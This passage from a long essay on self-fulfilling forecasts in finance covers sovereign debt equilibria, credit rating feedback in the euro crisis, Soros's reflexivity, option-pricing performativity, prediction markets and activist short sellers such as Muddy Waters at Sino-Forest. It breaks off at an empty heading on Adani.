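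A euro-area government resembled a bank without a lender of last resort. A government's main asset is its power to tax, which it can't quickly turn into cash, while some of its bonds fall due every few weeks. If nobody will buy new bonds, it can't repay the old ones, even if future taxes would cover them. Higher interest rates then force it to cut spending or raise taxes in a recession, which shrinks the economy and can make an illiquid state insolvent.

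### Two interest rates for the same state

Calvo (1988), in *Servicing the Public Debt*, showed that more than one interest rate on a government's debt can prove correct if lenders expect it. An example simpler than Calvo's models shows why.

A state needs to borrow 100 for a year. Its revenue will be 130 with probability 0.8 and 105 with probability 0.2. Lenders want an average return of 3 percent and get nothing if the state defaults.

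Suppose lenders expect no default and charge 3 percent on a loan of 100. The state owes 103, which it can pay even in a bad year, so the lenders' forecast is correct. Now suppose they expect a default in bad years. To get 103 on average from a loan that is repaid only 80 percent of the time, they must charge 28.75 percent, because 0.8 × 128.75 = 103. The state can pay 128.75 in a good year but not in a bad one, so this forecast is also correct.

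More generally, lenders who think the probability of default is $p$ ask for a repayment of $103/(1-p)$. If a rating agency publishes $p$ and lenders believe it, the forecast has the following effects.

| Published chance of default | Interest rate | Amount owed | Actual chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 103 | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 104 | 0% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 108.4 | 20% |
| 20% | 28.75% | 128.75 | 20% |
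| 25% | 37.3% | 137.3 | 100% |

A default forecast of just under 2 percent is enough to raise the state's actual chance of default from zero to one in five. If the forecast is above about 21 percent, the state would owe more than it could pay even in a good year. No interest rate would then satisfy lenders, and a state that needed the 100 to repay old debts would default at once. The consistent forecasts, those that are still right after publication, are 0, 20 and 100 percent.

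If the state needed to borrow only 80, it would owe 103 even at 28.75 percent and could always pay, so lenders would have no reason to charge that rate. Only the 3 percent rate would be an equilibrium. A state can therefore protect itself against pessimistic lenders by borrowing less.

The example exaggerates the danger by having the state refinance its whole debt at once. A real government pays the higher rate only on new bonds, including those that replace maturing ones. If it owes a year's output and replaces a seventh of its debt each year, a rise of 5 percentage points in its interest rate costs about 0.7 percent of output in the first year. Higher interest costs alone would ruin it only if lenders stayed pessimistic for years, but lenders could still ruin it quickly by refusing to lend.

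Calvo also found that a ceiling on the interest rate could remove the bad outcome. If the state in the example refuses to pay more than 5 percent, it never owes more than 105 and never defaults. But pessimistic lenders may not lend at 5 percent, so another lender has to be ready to do so.

### An agency whose rating changes the risk

A rating agency could call the state in the example perfectly safe or give it a 20 percent chance of default, and lenders' reactions would make either rating accurate. Manso (2011) studied this problem in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, published in 2013, for a firm that pays more interest when its rating falls.

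The firm's owners pay their lenders until earnings fall below a level they choose, then default. The agency's only aim is accuracy. If it becomes stricter, the firm pays more interest and its owners default sooner. The higher risk of default then justifies the stricter rating. This feedback can produce two equilibria in which the agency is equally accurate, a "soft" one with high ratings and few defaults and a "tough" one with low ratings and many defaults. In one numerical case, expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10 percent of the firm's value in the tough one. If the interest rate doesn't depend on the rating, only one rating policy is accurate.

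Manso's model also explains why ratings can fall several notches at once. As a firm weakens, the soft equilibrium can suddenly disappear. An accurate agency must then switch to the tough equilibrium, even though the firm's condition has barely changed.

An agency that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another. Manso suggests that agencies should also care whether the borrower survives, and that a small fee paid by the borrower for as long as it stays in business would give them enough reason to. Critics usually treat such fees as a conflict of interest, and Manso accepts that large ones would be. Competition between agencies can make matters worse. If the interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, either agency can make the other's ratings inaccurate by being stricter, and only the tough equilibrium remains.

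S&P struggled with this circularity after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Some of Enron's contracts had penalties that a downgrade would trigger. S&P said it usually ignored such clauses, because "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It corrected this policy in 2004.

Governments rarely sign contracts that tie interest to ratings, but a government that must keep replacing short-term debt is in a similar position, because a downgrade can raise the interest on its new debt. But a lenient rating may be worse for a government than for the firm in Manso's model, because it reduces the fear of a downgrade, which can discourage reckless borrowing.

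### The downgrades of 2010 to 2012

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 percent of output, roughly double its predecessor's figure. The final figure was above 15 percent. The spread on Greek bonds rose from 1.4 percentage points in October to 3.1 in March 2010. On 27 April, four days after Greece asked for emergency loans, S&P cut the country's rating by three notches to below investment grade. S&P downgraded Portugal the same day and Spain the next.

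The table gives the average spread, in percentage points, for the month before and the month after each downgrade. Moody's grades appear in S&P's notation.

| Country | Date and agency | Change in rating | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2010, S&P | BBB+ to BB+ | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Portugal | April 2010, S&P | A+ to A− | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Ireland | December 2010, Moody's | AA to BBB+ | 5.7 | 5.7 |
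| Greece | June 2011, S&P | B to CCC | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Portugal | July 2011, Moody's | BBB+ to BB | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Italy | January 2012, S&P | A to BBB+ | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Spain | April 2012, S&P | A to BBB+ | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Monthly averages can't separate the effect of a downgrade from that of other news, but they do show that the agencies often acted late. Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts in 2008, and supporting the banks pushed its 2010 deficit to 31 percent of output. It asked for a rescue on 21 November 2010. When Moody's cut Ireland's rating by five notches in December, the spread hardly changed.

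Portugal's downgrade in July 2011 looks more harmful. Portugal had asked for a rescue three months earlier, but its ten-year interest rate still rose from about 11 to about 13 percent within a week of the downgrade. Two days after the downgrade, the ECB announced that it would accept Portuguese bonds of any rating as security for loans to banks. This removed one way a further downgrade could do damage, and by August most of the rise had reversed.

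Italy's spread fell after its downgrade because the ECB was giving banks hundreds of billions of euros in three-year loans, and some banks used the money to buy government bonds. Spain's spread rose as losses at its banks came to light, and in June 2012 it asked for up to €100 billion to support them.

### Whether ratings drove the spreads

The accusation that rating agencies worsen crises dates from the Asian crisis. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz argued in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (1999) that the agencies failed to predict that crisis and then became too strict, perhaps to repair their reputations. They estimated that the agencies downgraded the Asian countries by more than their worsening economies justified, which raised the cost of borrowing and helped drive lenders away.

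The downgrades at the centre of their case came too late to have started the crisis, though late downgrades can still prolong one. Thailand was downgraded in October 1997, and Malaysia and Indonesia in December, months after their currencies had fallen. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, a later set of case studies, found that most downgrades came shortly before the crisis ended, and some when countries were already recovering.

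Gärtner and Griesbach (2012), in *Rating agencies, self-fulfilling prophecy and multiple equilibria*, made the strongest case against the agencies in Europe. Using yearly data on 25 rich countries from 1999 to 2011, they estimated how a country's finances and interest rate affect its rating, and how its rating affects its interest rate. A downgrade had little effect on a highly rated country's interest rate, but the effect grew further down the scale. Interest rates also seemed to overreact temporarily to downgrades, by about 0.8 percentage points per notch.

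Combining the two estimates, they found a stable equilibrium with high ratings and low interest rates, and a threshold beyond which downgrades and rising rates would reinforce each other until the country defaulted. They advised governments to stay well within the A grades. In the version published in 2017, they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strong enough to "permit" multiple equilibria.

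Estimates in the University of St. Gallen's *Rating agencies and the debt crisis* imply that Spain's rating should have fallen by half a notch rather than three, Ireland's by one and a half rather than seven, Portugal's by half a notch rather than eight, and Greece's by 0.14 of a notch rather than twelve.

The Greek figure is hard to believe. In March 2012 Greece's private lenders had to accept new bonds with less than half the face value of their old ones. A method that shows almost no reason to downgrade a country heading for such a default must be leaving something out. Greece's rating may already have been too high, so part of the fall corrected an old mistake. The method could also miss dangers that official debt figures didn't yet include, such as the hidden losses in Irish banks.

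El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, looked for the same vicious circle in monthly data on 46 countries from 1980 to January 2014, with 133 downgrades. They also estimated the effects in both directions, but found only the good equilibrium. The usual interest rate was not high enough at any rating to justify a further downgrade. Downgrades made further ones slightly more likely, and a rating below B+ could mean very high interest rates for years. But their simulations of past downgrades couldn't reproduce the worst jumps in interest rates. They attribute those jumps to changes in the countries' real condition or in how lenders judged it.

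Their review of event studies, which compare bond prices just before and after an announcement, helps explain why the accusation seems so plausible. Such studies usually find a strong reaction to downgrades, and one found that Fitch's downgrade of Greece in December 2009 raised the cost of insuring other euro members' debt against default. But most cover only about two weeks before and after the announcement. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz looked at a year on either side and found that downgrades tended to come when interest rates were near their peak.

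This result may not settle the European case, because many of the 46 countries had their own currencies, and De Grauwe and Ji's theory predicts that such countries escape self-fulfilling crises. An average across both groups could hide a vicious circle that exists only in a currency union. *Rating Agencies* (Url, 2012) provides a closer test. It studied four countries on the edge of the euro area between 1994 and 2011 and also found no vicious circle.

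El-Shagi and von Schweinitz also repeat the objection that it is inconsistent to claim both that agencies obviously err and that most investors follow them without noticing. But investors can notice a mistake and still have reason to sell. If a fund expects others to sell after a downgrade, because of their rules or because they expect everyone else to sell, it would expect to lose money by holding on.

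### Spreads that fundamentals don't explain

Lenders' fears could have been self-fulfilling even if ratings played little part. De Grauwe and Ji tested this with quarterly data on ten euro members and 14 rich countries with their own currencies, from 2000 to the third quarter of 2011. They estimated how much government debt, growth, competitiveness and the balance of trade and payments contributed to each country's spread, then measured how much spreads rose each quarter for other reasons.

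After 2008, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to GDP added about 1.2 percentage points to a euro member's spread, but only about 0.25 points to the spread of a country with its own currency. In Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, the part of the spread that fundamentals didn't explain had grown to about 5 points by the third quarter of 2011. Countries with their own currencies had no such surge, although many had equally large debts.

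The unexplained part accounted for most of the rise in Spain's spread since early 2008, about half of the rise in Ireland's and Portugal's, and less than 40 percent of the rise in Greece's. De Grauwe and Ji therefore concluded that lenders had good reason to worry about Greece but may have misjudged Spain.

As in the studies of bank failures, the unexplained part isn't a direct measure of panic, because it also reflects news to which lenders could reasonably react, such as weaker growth forecasts and hints from European leaders that lenders would have to share the cost of future rescues. Url similarly attributes more than half of the variation in spreads to changes in investors' appetite for risk, which can occur without anyone forecasting a particular default.

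### Draghi's promise

By July 2012 Spain's ten-year interest rate had reached a record 7.6 percent. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told an investment conference in London that the ECB would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and that this would be enough (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*). Milliken and Zaharia (2012), in *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act*, reported that Spain and Italy had wanted such action for months.

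Spain's rate fell to 7 percent the same day, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). In September the ECB set out Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme that allowed it to buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, provided the government had agreed to a European rescue programme and its conditions. The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme, but Spain's average spread fell from about 5.5 points in July to 4.0 in December, and Italy's fell from 4.8 to 3.2. By December 2013 Spain's was 2.3.

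Fundamentals can't easily explain the fall in Spain's spread. It narrowed by more than a third between the end of 2011 and the end of 2013, while government debt rose from about 70 percent of output to about 95 percent. Ratings don't explain the fall either. S&P cut Spain by another two notches in October 2012, to the lowest investment grade, and the spread hardly moved.

Unlike an optimistic forecast, Draghi's promise changed what lenders stood to lose. In the two-rate example, a central bank could offer to lend to the state at 5 percent whatever anyone else believed. The state could then always repay, so private lenders would lend at 3 percent and the central bank would never have to lend. Draghi's statement worked like credible deposit insurance or Calvo's interest-rate ceiling.

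A promise of this kind can also lower the spread of an insolvent state. If revenue in a bad year were 95 instead of 105, the state would still default in bad years even at 5 percent interest, and the central bank would bear the loss. Part of the fall in spreads in 2012 may have reflected lenders' hopes of such a subsidy. European leaders had also agreed in June to supervise banks jointly, which probably helped. But Spain and Italy went on repaying their debts in full, so much of their spreads in July 2012 probably came from fear of a default or an exit from the euro that didn't have to happen. Greece's lenders had much more to worry about than other lenders' fears, and its spread was still about 12 points in December 2012, after its default.

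### The rules on when to publish

In 2013 the EU changed the law on how agencies may publish sovereign ratings. An agency that rates a government without being asked must announce its publication dates at the end of the previous year, with no more than three dates a year for each country. It must publish on a Friday, after European markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. It may depart from the calendar only if its other legal duties require it, and must then explain why. It must also review sovereign ratings every six months and show governments its decision a full working day before publication so they can point out errors.

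A weekend gives a government and the ECB time to respond, and investors time to read the agency's reasons, before anyone can trade. But a fixed date may make a rating a stronger public signal, because every investor knows that the others are waiting for the same announcement. Agencies may also have to withhold bad news for weeks, while lenders who already know it withdraw their money.

The same law required financial firms not to rely mechanically on ratings. This addresses a more direct cause of harm than the calendar does, since a fund that doesn't have to sell after a downgrade can ignore one it thinks is mistaken. How well either change has worked is hard to tell, because the ECB's promise was already in place when the law took effect.

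## Reflexivity in asset markets

A rating downgrade can worsen a government's finances by raising the interest it pays. A high share price can similarly help a company by letting it raise money cheaply. George Soros, the investor who sold sterling in 1992, built a general theory of this two-way influence, which he called reflexivity.

### Two functions that feed each other

In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2013), he gives people's thinking two functions. The cognitive function is to understand a situation, and the manipulative function is to change it to one's advantage. *The Alchemy of Finance*, his book of 1987, writes them as a pair of equations,

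$$y = f(x), \qquad x = \Phi(y),$$

where $x$ is the situation and $y$ is what participants think of it. Substituting one into the other gives $y = f(\Phi(y))$. Most economists would look for a $y$ that solves this, which would be a consistent forecast. Soros thinks markets rarely settle on one, because people's views are always partly wrong and the situation has moved by the time they correct them.

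Feedback between views and reality can shrink mistakes (negative feedback) or enlarge them (positive feedback). According to Soros, a boom needs a real trend and a misconception about that trend, each strengthening the other. The boom starts slowly, speeds up, and survives setbacks, which makes people more confident. A "twilight period" follows, in which many investors have lost faith but keep buying. The crash that comes next is faster than the boom because falling prices force people who borrowed to sell.

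Critics told Soros that everybody knows moods affect prices. He replied that his point was instead that prices can change the fundamentals they are supposed to reflect. John Cassidy quoted this reply in *The New York Review of Books* in 2008.

### The property trusts of the 1970s

Soros's clearest example is the American real estate investment trust, a company that owns property or lends against it and pays no corporate tax if it hands nearly all its income to shareholders. Because it can keep little of its profit, it has to borrow or issue shares to grow. In February 1970 Soros wrote a note for investors about trusts that lent to builders. According to Mallaby's *More Money Than God* (2010), he rejected the usual method of forecasting a company's earnings and then deciding what to pay for them, because the price investors paid for these trusts' shares would help determine the earnings.

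The note starts with a trust that has $10 of capital per share (its book value) and earns 12 percent on it, or $1.20 a share. Investors like the trust and pay $20 a share. If the trust doubles its capital by selling new shares at that price, book value rises to $13.33 a share and earnings rise to $1.60, although it still earns 12 percent on its capital. The table continues the example for a trust with 800 shares, assuming that investors keep paying twice book value.

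| | Capital | Shares | Book value per share | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $8,000 | 800 | $10.00 | $1.20 |
| After one issue | $16,000 | 1,200 | $13.33 | $1.60 |
| After two | $32,000 | 1,800 | $17.78 | $2.13 |
| After three | $64,000 | 2,700 | $23.70 | $2.84 |

Earnings per share grow by a third each time, which seems to justify the high price. If investors had paid only book value, the trust would have had to double its number of shares to double its capital, and earnings per share would have stayed at $1.20. So whether earnings per share grow depends on whether investors expect them to.

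But the growth comes from the new shareholders, who pay $20 for a claim on $13.33 of capital. It also requires the trust to double in size with each share issue, so after ten issues it would be about a thousand times its original size. The misconception, in Soros's terms, is to treat earnings growth as independent of the share price.

Soros predicted that the trusts would go through four stages. In the first, investors' enthusiasm lets the trusts grow. In the second, a housing boom and cheap bank credit speed up their growth, and new trusts open. In the third, competition pushes the trusts into riskier loans, builders put up more than they can sell, and banks panic and call in their credit. In the fourth, share prices fall, earnings stop growing, and the weaker trusts fail. He told readers to buy anyway because the fourth stage was a long way off.

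Soros's note was a published forecast. He recalls in *The Alchemy of Finance* that fund managers copied it so eagerly that the few existing trusts nearly doubled in price within about a month. The high prices attracted many new trusts, and the shares fell almost as fast as they had risen. A slower and longer boom followed. Soros sold at a profit, reread his note a few years later when bad loans were appearing, and bet against the whole group. Most of the trusts he bet against went broke.

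The note probably caused the first jump, but its influence on what followed is less certain. The trusts could already sell shares above book value before Soros wrote it, and rising interest rates and a recession would have hurt builders in 1974 whatever investors had believed in 1970. The high share prices had a clearer effect, since they let the trusts raise money for loans and buildings that would not otherwise have existed.

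### Whether the theory can fail a test

Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, reviewed *The Alchemy of Finance* and doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations. Cassidy, who was more sympathetic, still found the presentation "a bit garbled".

The more serious complaint is that the theory fits whatever happens. Soros can say that a boom passed a test if it continues after a setback, or that negative feedback stopped it if it fades early. In *Financial Markets*, a 2009 lecture, he conceded that the model can't predict whether a boom will survive a test. He had thought the crisis of 1997–98 would end a decades-long expansion of credit, but it didn't. He still holds that the order of the stages is predictable, though not how long each will last, and that governments can interrupt the sequence at any point.

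In a 1994 talk to a conference of economists, *The Theory of Reflexivity*, Soros said he had overstated his case by declaring scientific methods useless for studying society. He also said that reflexivity matters because it occurs only intermittently, which allows for markets where it is absent. In the 2013 paper he called both his own theory and the efficient-market theory "pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards", referring to the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He thinks social science can't fully meet that rule, because people's thoughts are part of what it studies and nobody can observe or repeat them exactly. He offers his trading as a substitute. Each position is a conjecture that is refuted if it loses money, and on the whole his positions haven't lost money.

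Soros's profits are weak evidence for his theory of reflexivity. Thousands of people speculate, and we hear about the theories of those who got rich. A trader can also profit from faulty reasoning. In August 1985 Soros began a diary of his trades, which avoids the problem of hindsight. He bet heavily against the dollar, partly because he expected a crisis in American banking. The crisis never came, but his fund made $30 million overnight in September, when five governments agreed to push the dollar down. He wrote in the diary, "I keep on expecting developments that do not materialize".

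Parts of the theory have precise versions. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2013) reviews models in which each person's choice depends on personal inclination, public information and what others have chosen. When imitation is weak, a gradual change in information shifts opinion smoothly. When imitation exceeds a threshold, the same change makes opinion jump, which is roughly what Soros describes at the end of the twilight period.

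### Prices that change what firms do

In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), the economists Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein surveyed evidence that share prices affect real decisions in two main ways. Managers, lenders and regulators can learn from a price, because it combines information from many traders, some of whom know things the managers don't. Managers also care about the price if their pay or jobs depend on it, and may cut useful long-term spending to support it.

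They therefore distinguish a price that forecasts a firm's value well from one that reveals what somebody needs to know to make a good decision. A price can do the first without the second. Suppose traders know that a firm is worth 40 a share under its present manager and 60 under a new one, and that the board will replace the manager only if the share price shows that something is wrong. If the price is 40, the board replaces the manager and the shares turn out to be worth 60. If the price is 60, the board keeps the manager and the shares turn out to be worth 40. Each price therefore leads to a decision that makes it wrong. A price of 50 would be right on average, but only if the board responded to it by replacing the manager with a probability of one half.

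To measure such effects, researchers need prices that moved for reasons unrelated to the firm. Edmans, Goldstein and Wei Jiang used cases in which mutual funds had to sell whatever they held because investors were withdrawing money. They estimated that moving from a fairly high valuation to a fairly low one raised a firm's chance of receiving a takeover bid by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 6 percent a year. However, Malcolm Wardlaw showed in 2020 that the usual measure of forced selling includes the share's own return, so the price falls were less independent of the firm's condition than they seemed. There is good evidence that prices influence managers, but the size of the effect is less certain.

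### A formula that traders carried onto the floor

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked whether an economic theory could make a market behave as the theory described. He studied options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for what an option should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago that spring. MacKenzie described this history in a 2003 article with Yuval Millo and in his own book, *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006).

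On the opening day, one trader found options selling for 30 to 40 percent more than the formula implied. Black then began selling sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor. If an option was listed at $4 on the sheet but trading at $5.50, a trader could sell it, hedge by holding some of the shares, and expect to keep most of the difference. Enough of these sales pushed market prices towards the calculated ones. By the late 1970s the typical gap had shrunk to about 2 percent.

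The formula needs an estimate of how much the share price will vary, and one can work backwards from an option's price to the estimate it implies. The formula predicts that options on the same share or index that expire on the same date will all imply the same estimate. This was close to true in 1986 for options on the main American share index.

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20 percent, which was practically impossible under the assumptions of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula. Since then, options that pay out after a steep fall have cost much more than the formula implies when the same volatility estimate is used for all options. MacKenzie suggests that option theory may have helped to undermine itself. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy, derived from option theory, of selling shares as prices fall, and this selling added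 to the crash. He calls this counterperformativity, but he is cautious because nobody knows how much of the fall the selling caused, and markets with little portfolio insurance also crashed.

The evidence from before the crash may have another explanation. Trading became cheaper and hedging easier during the 1970s, so the market came to resemble the formula's assumptions for reasons that had little to do with the formula. Investors can also price contracts fairly close to the formula's values without knowing the formula. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh found that investors in Johannesburg did so with similar contracts between 1909 and 1922.

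People also had a different reason to act on the formula than they have to act on a rumour about a bank. A trader who sold at $5.50 and hedged could profit even if nobody else ever bought a sheet. A formula that valued the same option at $12 would have cost its users money until they stopped using it. MacKenzie's case therefore suggests that a widely used model can speed up a market's move towards roughly correct prices, and can hide a danger that all its users have left out. It gives little reason to think that prices would have moved to match just any formula.

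### Forecasters in the laboratory

Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra isolated the effect of the direction of feedback in an experiment published in 2009. Groups of six students forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more the more accurate they were. A computer then set the price from the average forecast $\bar f$, apart from a small random disturbance, by one of two rules:

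$$p = 60 - \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar f - 60) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = 60 + \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar f - 60).$$

High forecasts lower the price under the first rule, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more, and raise it under the second, as when investors who expect a share to rise buy it. The students knew the direction of the effect but not the equation. Each rule has only one consistent forecast, which is 60 in both cases.

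When high forecasts lowered the price, it settled near 60 within a few rounds. When high forecasts raised the price, in most groups it swung slowly above and below 60, sometimes for the whole session. The members of these groups soon made nearly identical forecasts, but they agreed on a price other than 60.

The size of the errors explains much of this. If everyone forecasts 70, the first rule gives a price of about 50.5, and they are all wrong by nearly 20. The second rule gives about 69.5, so they are wrong by only half a point and have little reason to reconsider. Extrapolating a trend also works under the second rule. After prices of 62 and 64, students might guess 66. The second rule then gives 65.7, which seems to confirm the trend, while the first gives 54.3.

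Prices can therefore keep swinging even if only one forecast is exactly right, provided that wrong forecasts come nearly true. Sonnemans and Tuinstra later found that prices settled quickly when a one-point rise in the forecasts raised the price by only two thirds of a point. In these experiments the price depended only on the forecasts, and no professional traders could bet against a mistake, so real markets may correct themselves better. But the students' forecasts moved together even though the students could not see one another's.

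### When investors follow an oracle

In April 2026, Saul Levmore, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Warren Buffett as an example to consider what happens to a forecaster whom everyone trusts. Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, beat the American stock market for decades, even after adjusting for risk, and other investors watch what it buys.

Suppose Buffett buys a share at $30 and the purchase pushes the price to $33. Followers may still be right to buy at $33, because he chose this company out of thousands and presumably expects it to gain more than 10 percent. Their buying raises the price further, so his choice looks good before the company has reported any results. If its earnings then disappoint, the price falls back.

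A warning can also prove false because people believe it. Suppose Buffett says that private equity, the business of buying and running companies that aren't on the stock exchange, will earn poor returns. Investors pull out, and shares in private equity firms fall, which seems to confirm the warning. But firms with less money to invest can be choosier. If ten available companies would return 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2 percent, buying all ten earns an average of 11 percent, while buying only the best five earns 16. Returns therefore improve, making Buffett look mistaken.

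His record then no longer measures his skill, since followers have inflated some of his successes and caused some of his failures. Levmore proposes testing a forecaster on predictions that nobody else sees. The forecaster could also state what the prediction assumes. For example, the forecast "Private equity will return 11 percent if it keeps attracting this much money" would have been correct.

Levmore admits that this would be hard to show with data, because private equity's returns depend on many other things and its risk is hard to measure. He also expects the effect to fade with repetition, as investors learn to buy after the oracle's followers have sold. The part about money flows has better support. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in a 2004 model that investors will keep giving money to a skilled fund manager until the fund is too big to beat the market, so a highly skilled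 manager can have an ordinary recent record.

### Prediction market prices as public forecasts

Prediction markets publish forecasts continuously. If a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins sells for 80 cents, the price implies roughly an 80 percent chance that the candidate will win, and everyone knows that everyone else can see it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such prices can coordinate donors, journalists and officials as well as inform them.

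According to the paper, a price move is likely to be self-fulfilling when it lasts, many different traders are behind it, people trust the market and no rival signal, such as a poll, contradicts it. The move is likely to influence donors and the press more than ordinary voters. A donor who sees a candidate's chances collapse may stop giving, which makes the collapse more likely. The price can instead be self-defeating if the favourite's supporters stay at home or the other side works harder. The conditions for influence don't determine whether the price will be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

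Its evidence comes mostly from the 2024 American presidential election. The table shows changes, in cents, in Donald Trump's price on Polymarket, the largest of these markets.

| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with Joe Biden, June | +11.1 | +2.0 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump, July | +10.9 | +10.9 |
| Biden's withdrawal, July | −3.9 | −2.0 |

Nechepurenko combines persistence, agreement among traders and the number of traders involved into a credibility index, and rates only the assassination attempt as a strong signal. The scores are rough estimates because data on individual traders weren't available. More importantly, the index describes prices and doesn't measure how anyone responded to them. A price may hold its gain simply because the news was important. The debate gets the lowest score, yet it came before the clearest case of politicians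 changing course. The market's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from 19 to about 50 percent within a day of the debate, and he later withdrew. But donors and party leaders had also watched the debate, and Nechepurenko accepts that nobody has measured how much the odds added to its effect.

In Joshua Clinton and T. Huang's study of more than 2,500 markets in that election, which Nechepurenko cites, 93 percent of markets on the small exchange PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, the most visible of the three. The exchanges differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that size made forecasts worse. Polymarket seems to have had the most influence in the summer, when trading was thin and a fairly small order could move the price.

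On the day of the 2016 referendum, markets put the chance of Britain staying in the European Union at about 75 percent. That October, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton an 84 to 90 percent chance of winning the presidency. Both forecasts may have made some Remain and Clinton supporters complacent. The forecasts may also have missed by chance, since events with a 75 percent chance fail to happen a quarter of the time. Nechepurenko concludes that the available data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

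## Activist short sellers and their reports

An activist short seller bets that a company's shares will fall, then publishes a report explaining why they should. If readers believe the report and sell, the price drops and the short seller makes money.

To sell short, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender, as traders did with pounds in 1992. Someone who sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $20 makes $50,000 before fees if the price falls to $15. If the price rises to $50, the investor loses $300,000, and the potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. Share lenders also charge a fee and can usually ask for their shares back at any time. A short seller who is right about a company can therefore run out of money before other investors recognize its problems.

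Activist short sellers publish reports to make a share price fall sooner. They borrow shares and sell them, release the report, and buy the shares back after the company's shareholders have sold and the price has fallen. Instead of borrowing shares, some buy put options, which gain value when the price falls.

A report can lower a share price by exposing a real problem, such as invented sales. It can also lower the price for a few days with claims that readers later reject. Or it can damage the company itself by scaring off lenders, customers or buyers of new shares. Only this damage can make a false report come true, because people's reaction to the report then makes the company worth less. The short seller can profit in all three cases, but in the second has to buy back the shares before the price recovers.

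### How an attack without information can pay

Someone who knows nothing about a company can't normally expect to make money by selling its shares short, because selling pushes the price down and buying the shares back pushes it up by about as much. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) showed that such a trader can profit if managers use the share price to decide whether to invest.

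In one model, a company is considering a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. A speculator may know which it is or may know nothing, and nobody else can tell. The speculator can trade twice and can hide a sale among the orders of people who trade for unrelated reasons. A dealer sets each price after seeing the total orders, and the company's manager looks at the trading before deciding whether to go ahead.

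An invented example shows where the profit comes from. The shares are worth 100 without the project, 130 with a good project and 80 with a bad one. Good and bad are equally likely, so the average is 105, and a manager who learned nothing from the market would invest. Suppose there is an even chance that the speculator knows which kind the project is, and that speculators buy if they know it is good and sell if they know it is bad or don't know. A manager who sees the speculator selling infers that the chance of a good project is only one in three. The project is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 40 percent, so the manager cancels it.

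Before anyone can tell which way the speculator is trading, the shares have a one in four chance of ending up worth 130 and a three in four chance of ending up worth 100, so the dealer prices them at 107.50. A speculator who knows nothing can sell at that price, then sell more shares openly so that the manager cancels and the shares are worth 100. The second sale earns nothing, because the price has already fallen to 100, but it secures a profit of 7.50 a share on the first.

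Of that profit, 2.50 arises because the price of 107.50 reflects the chance that the speculator has information that will steer the manager towards the right decision. This speculator has none, so the shares are worth 105 on average. The other 5 comes from the cancellation. The example takes the speculator's behaviour as given, but in the full model speculators choose their trades and often have to randomise.

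The same trick doesn't work with buying. An uninformed buyer would pay 107.50 for shares worth 105, and misleading the manager into an unwise investment would make those shares worth even less. Goldstein and Guembel see this difference between buying and selling as a possible justification for restricting short sales. The trick works only if selling can change the manager's decision, which is more likely when the project is barely worthwhile, its outcome is very uncertain, or the manager expects to learn a lot from the market.

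The speculator in Goldstein and Guembel's model publishes nothing. An activist who publishes a report could persuade a manager with much less selling, and the report would also reach the company's lenders. Goldstein and Guembel note that their result also holds if a low share price cuts a company off from capital. This is probably the more common danger for activists' targets.

### Sino-Forest, 2011

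Sino-Forest, a company listed in Toronto, said it owned and traded timber in China. It raised about $3 billion from investors between 2003 and 2010. On 2 June 2011 Muddy Waters, short seller Carson Block's firm, called Sino-Forest a fraud and said it had overstated its timber purchases in Yunnan province by about $900 million. Muddy Waters valued the shares at less than $1. They closed at C$18.21 the day before the report and at C$5.23 the day after.

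Sino-Forest denied the accusations. Its independent directors hired accountants, who confirmed that the company had the cash it claimed but couldn't fully verify that it owned the trees. The Ontario Securities Commission halted trading in the shares in August 2011, and the company filed for creditor protection in March 2012. Shareholders lost nearly everything. In 2017 the commission's tribunal found that Sino-Forest and its former chief executive, Allen Chan, had committed fraud, and in 2018 an Ontario judge ordered Chan to pay about $2.6 billion in damages.

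The Muddy Waters report cut Sino-Forest off from new money, and a false report might have ruined a sound company in the same way. But much of Sino-Forest's timber didn't exist, and the report didn't cause that. Without the report, the company might have lasted for years on money from new investors, so the report mainly changed when it collapsed and who bore the losses. Existing shareholders lost their money sooner, while the people who would have bought the next issue of shares or bonds kept theirs.

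### Adani, 2023

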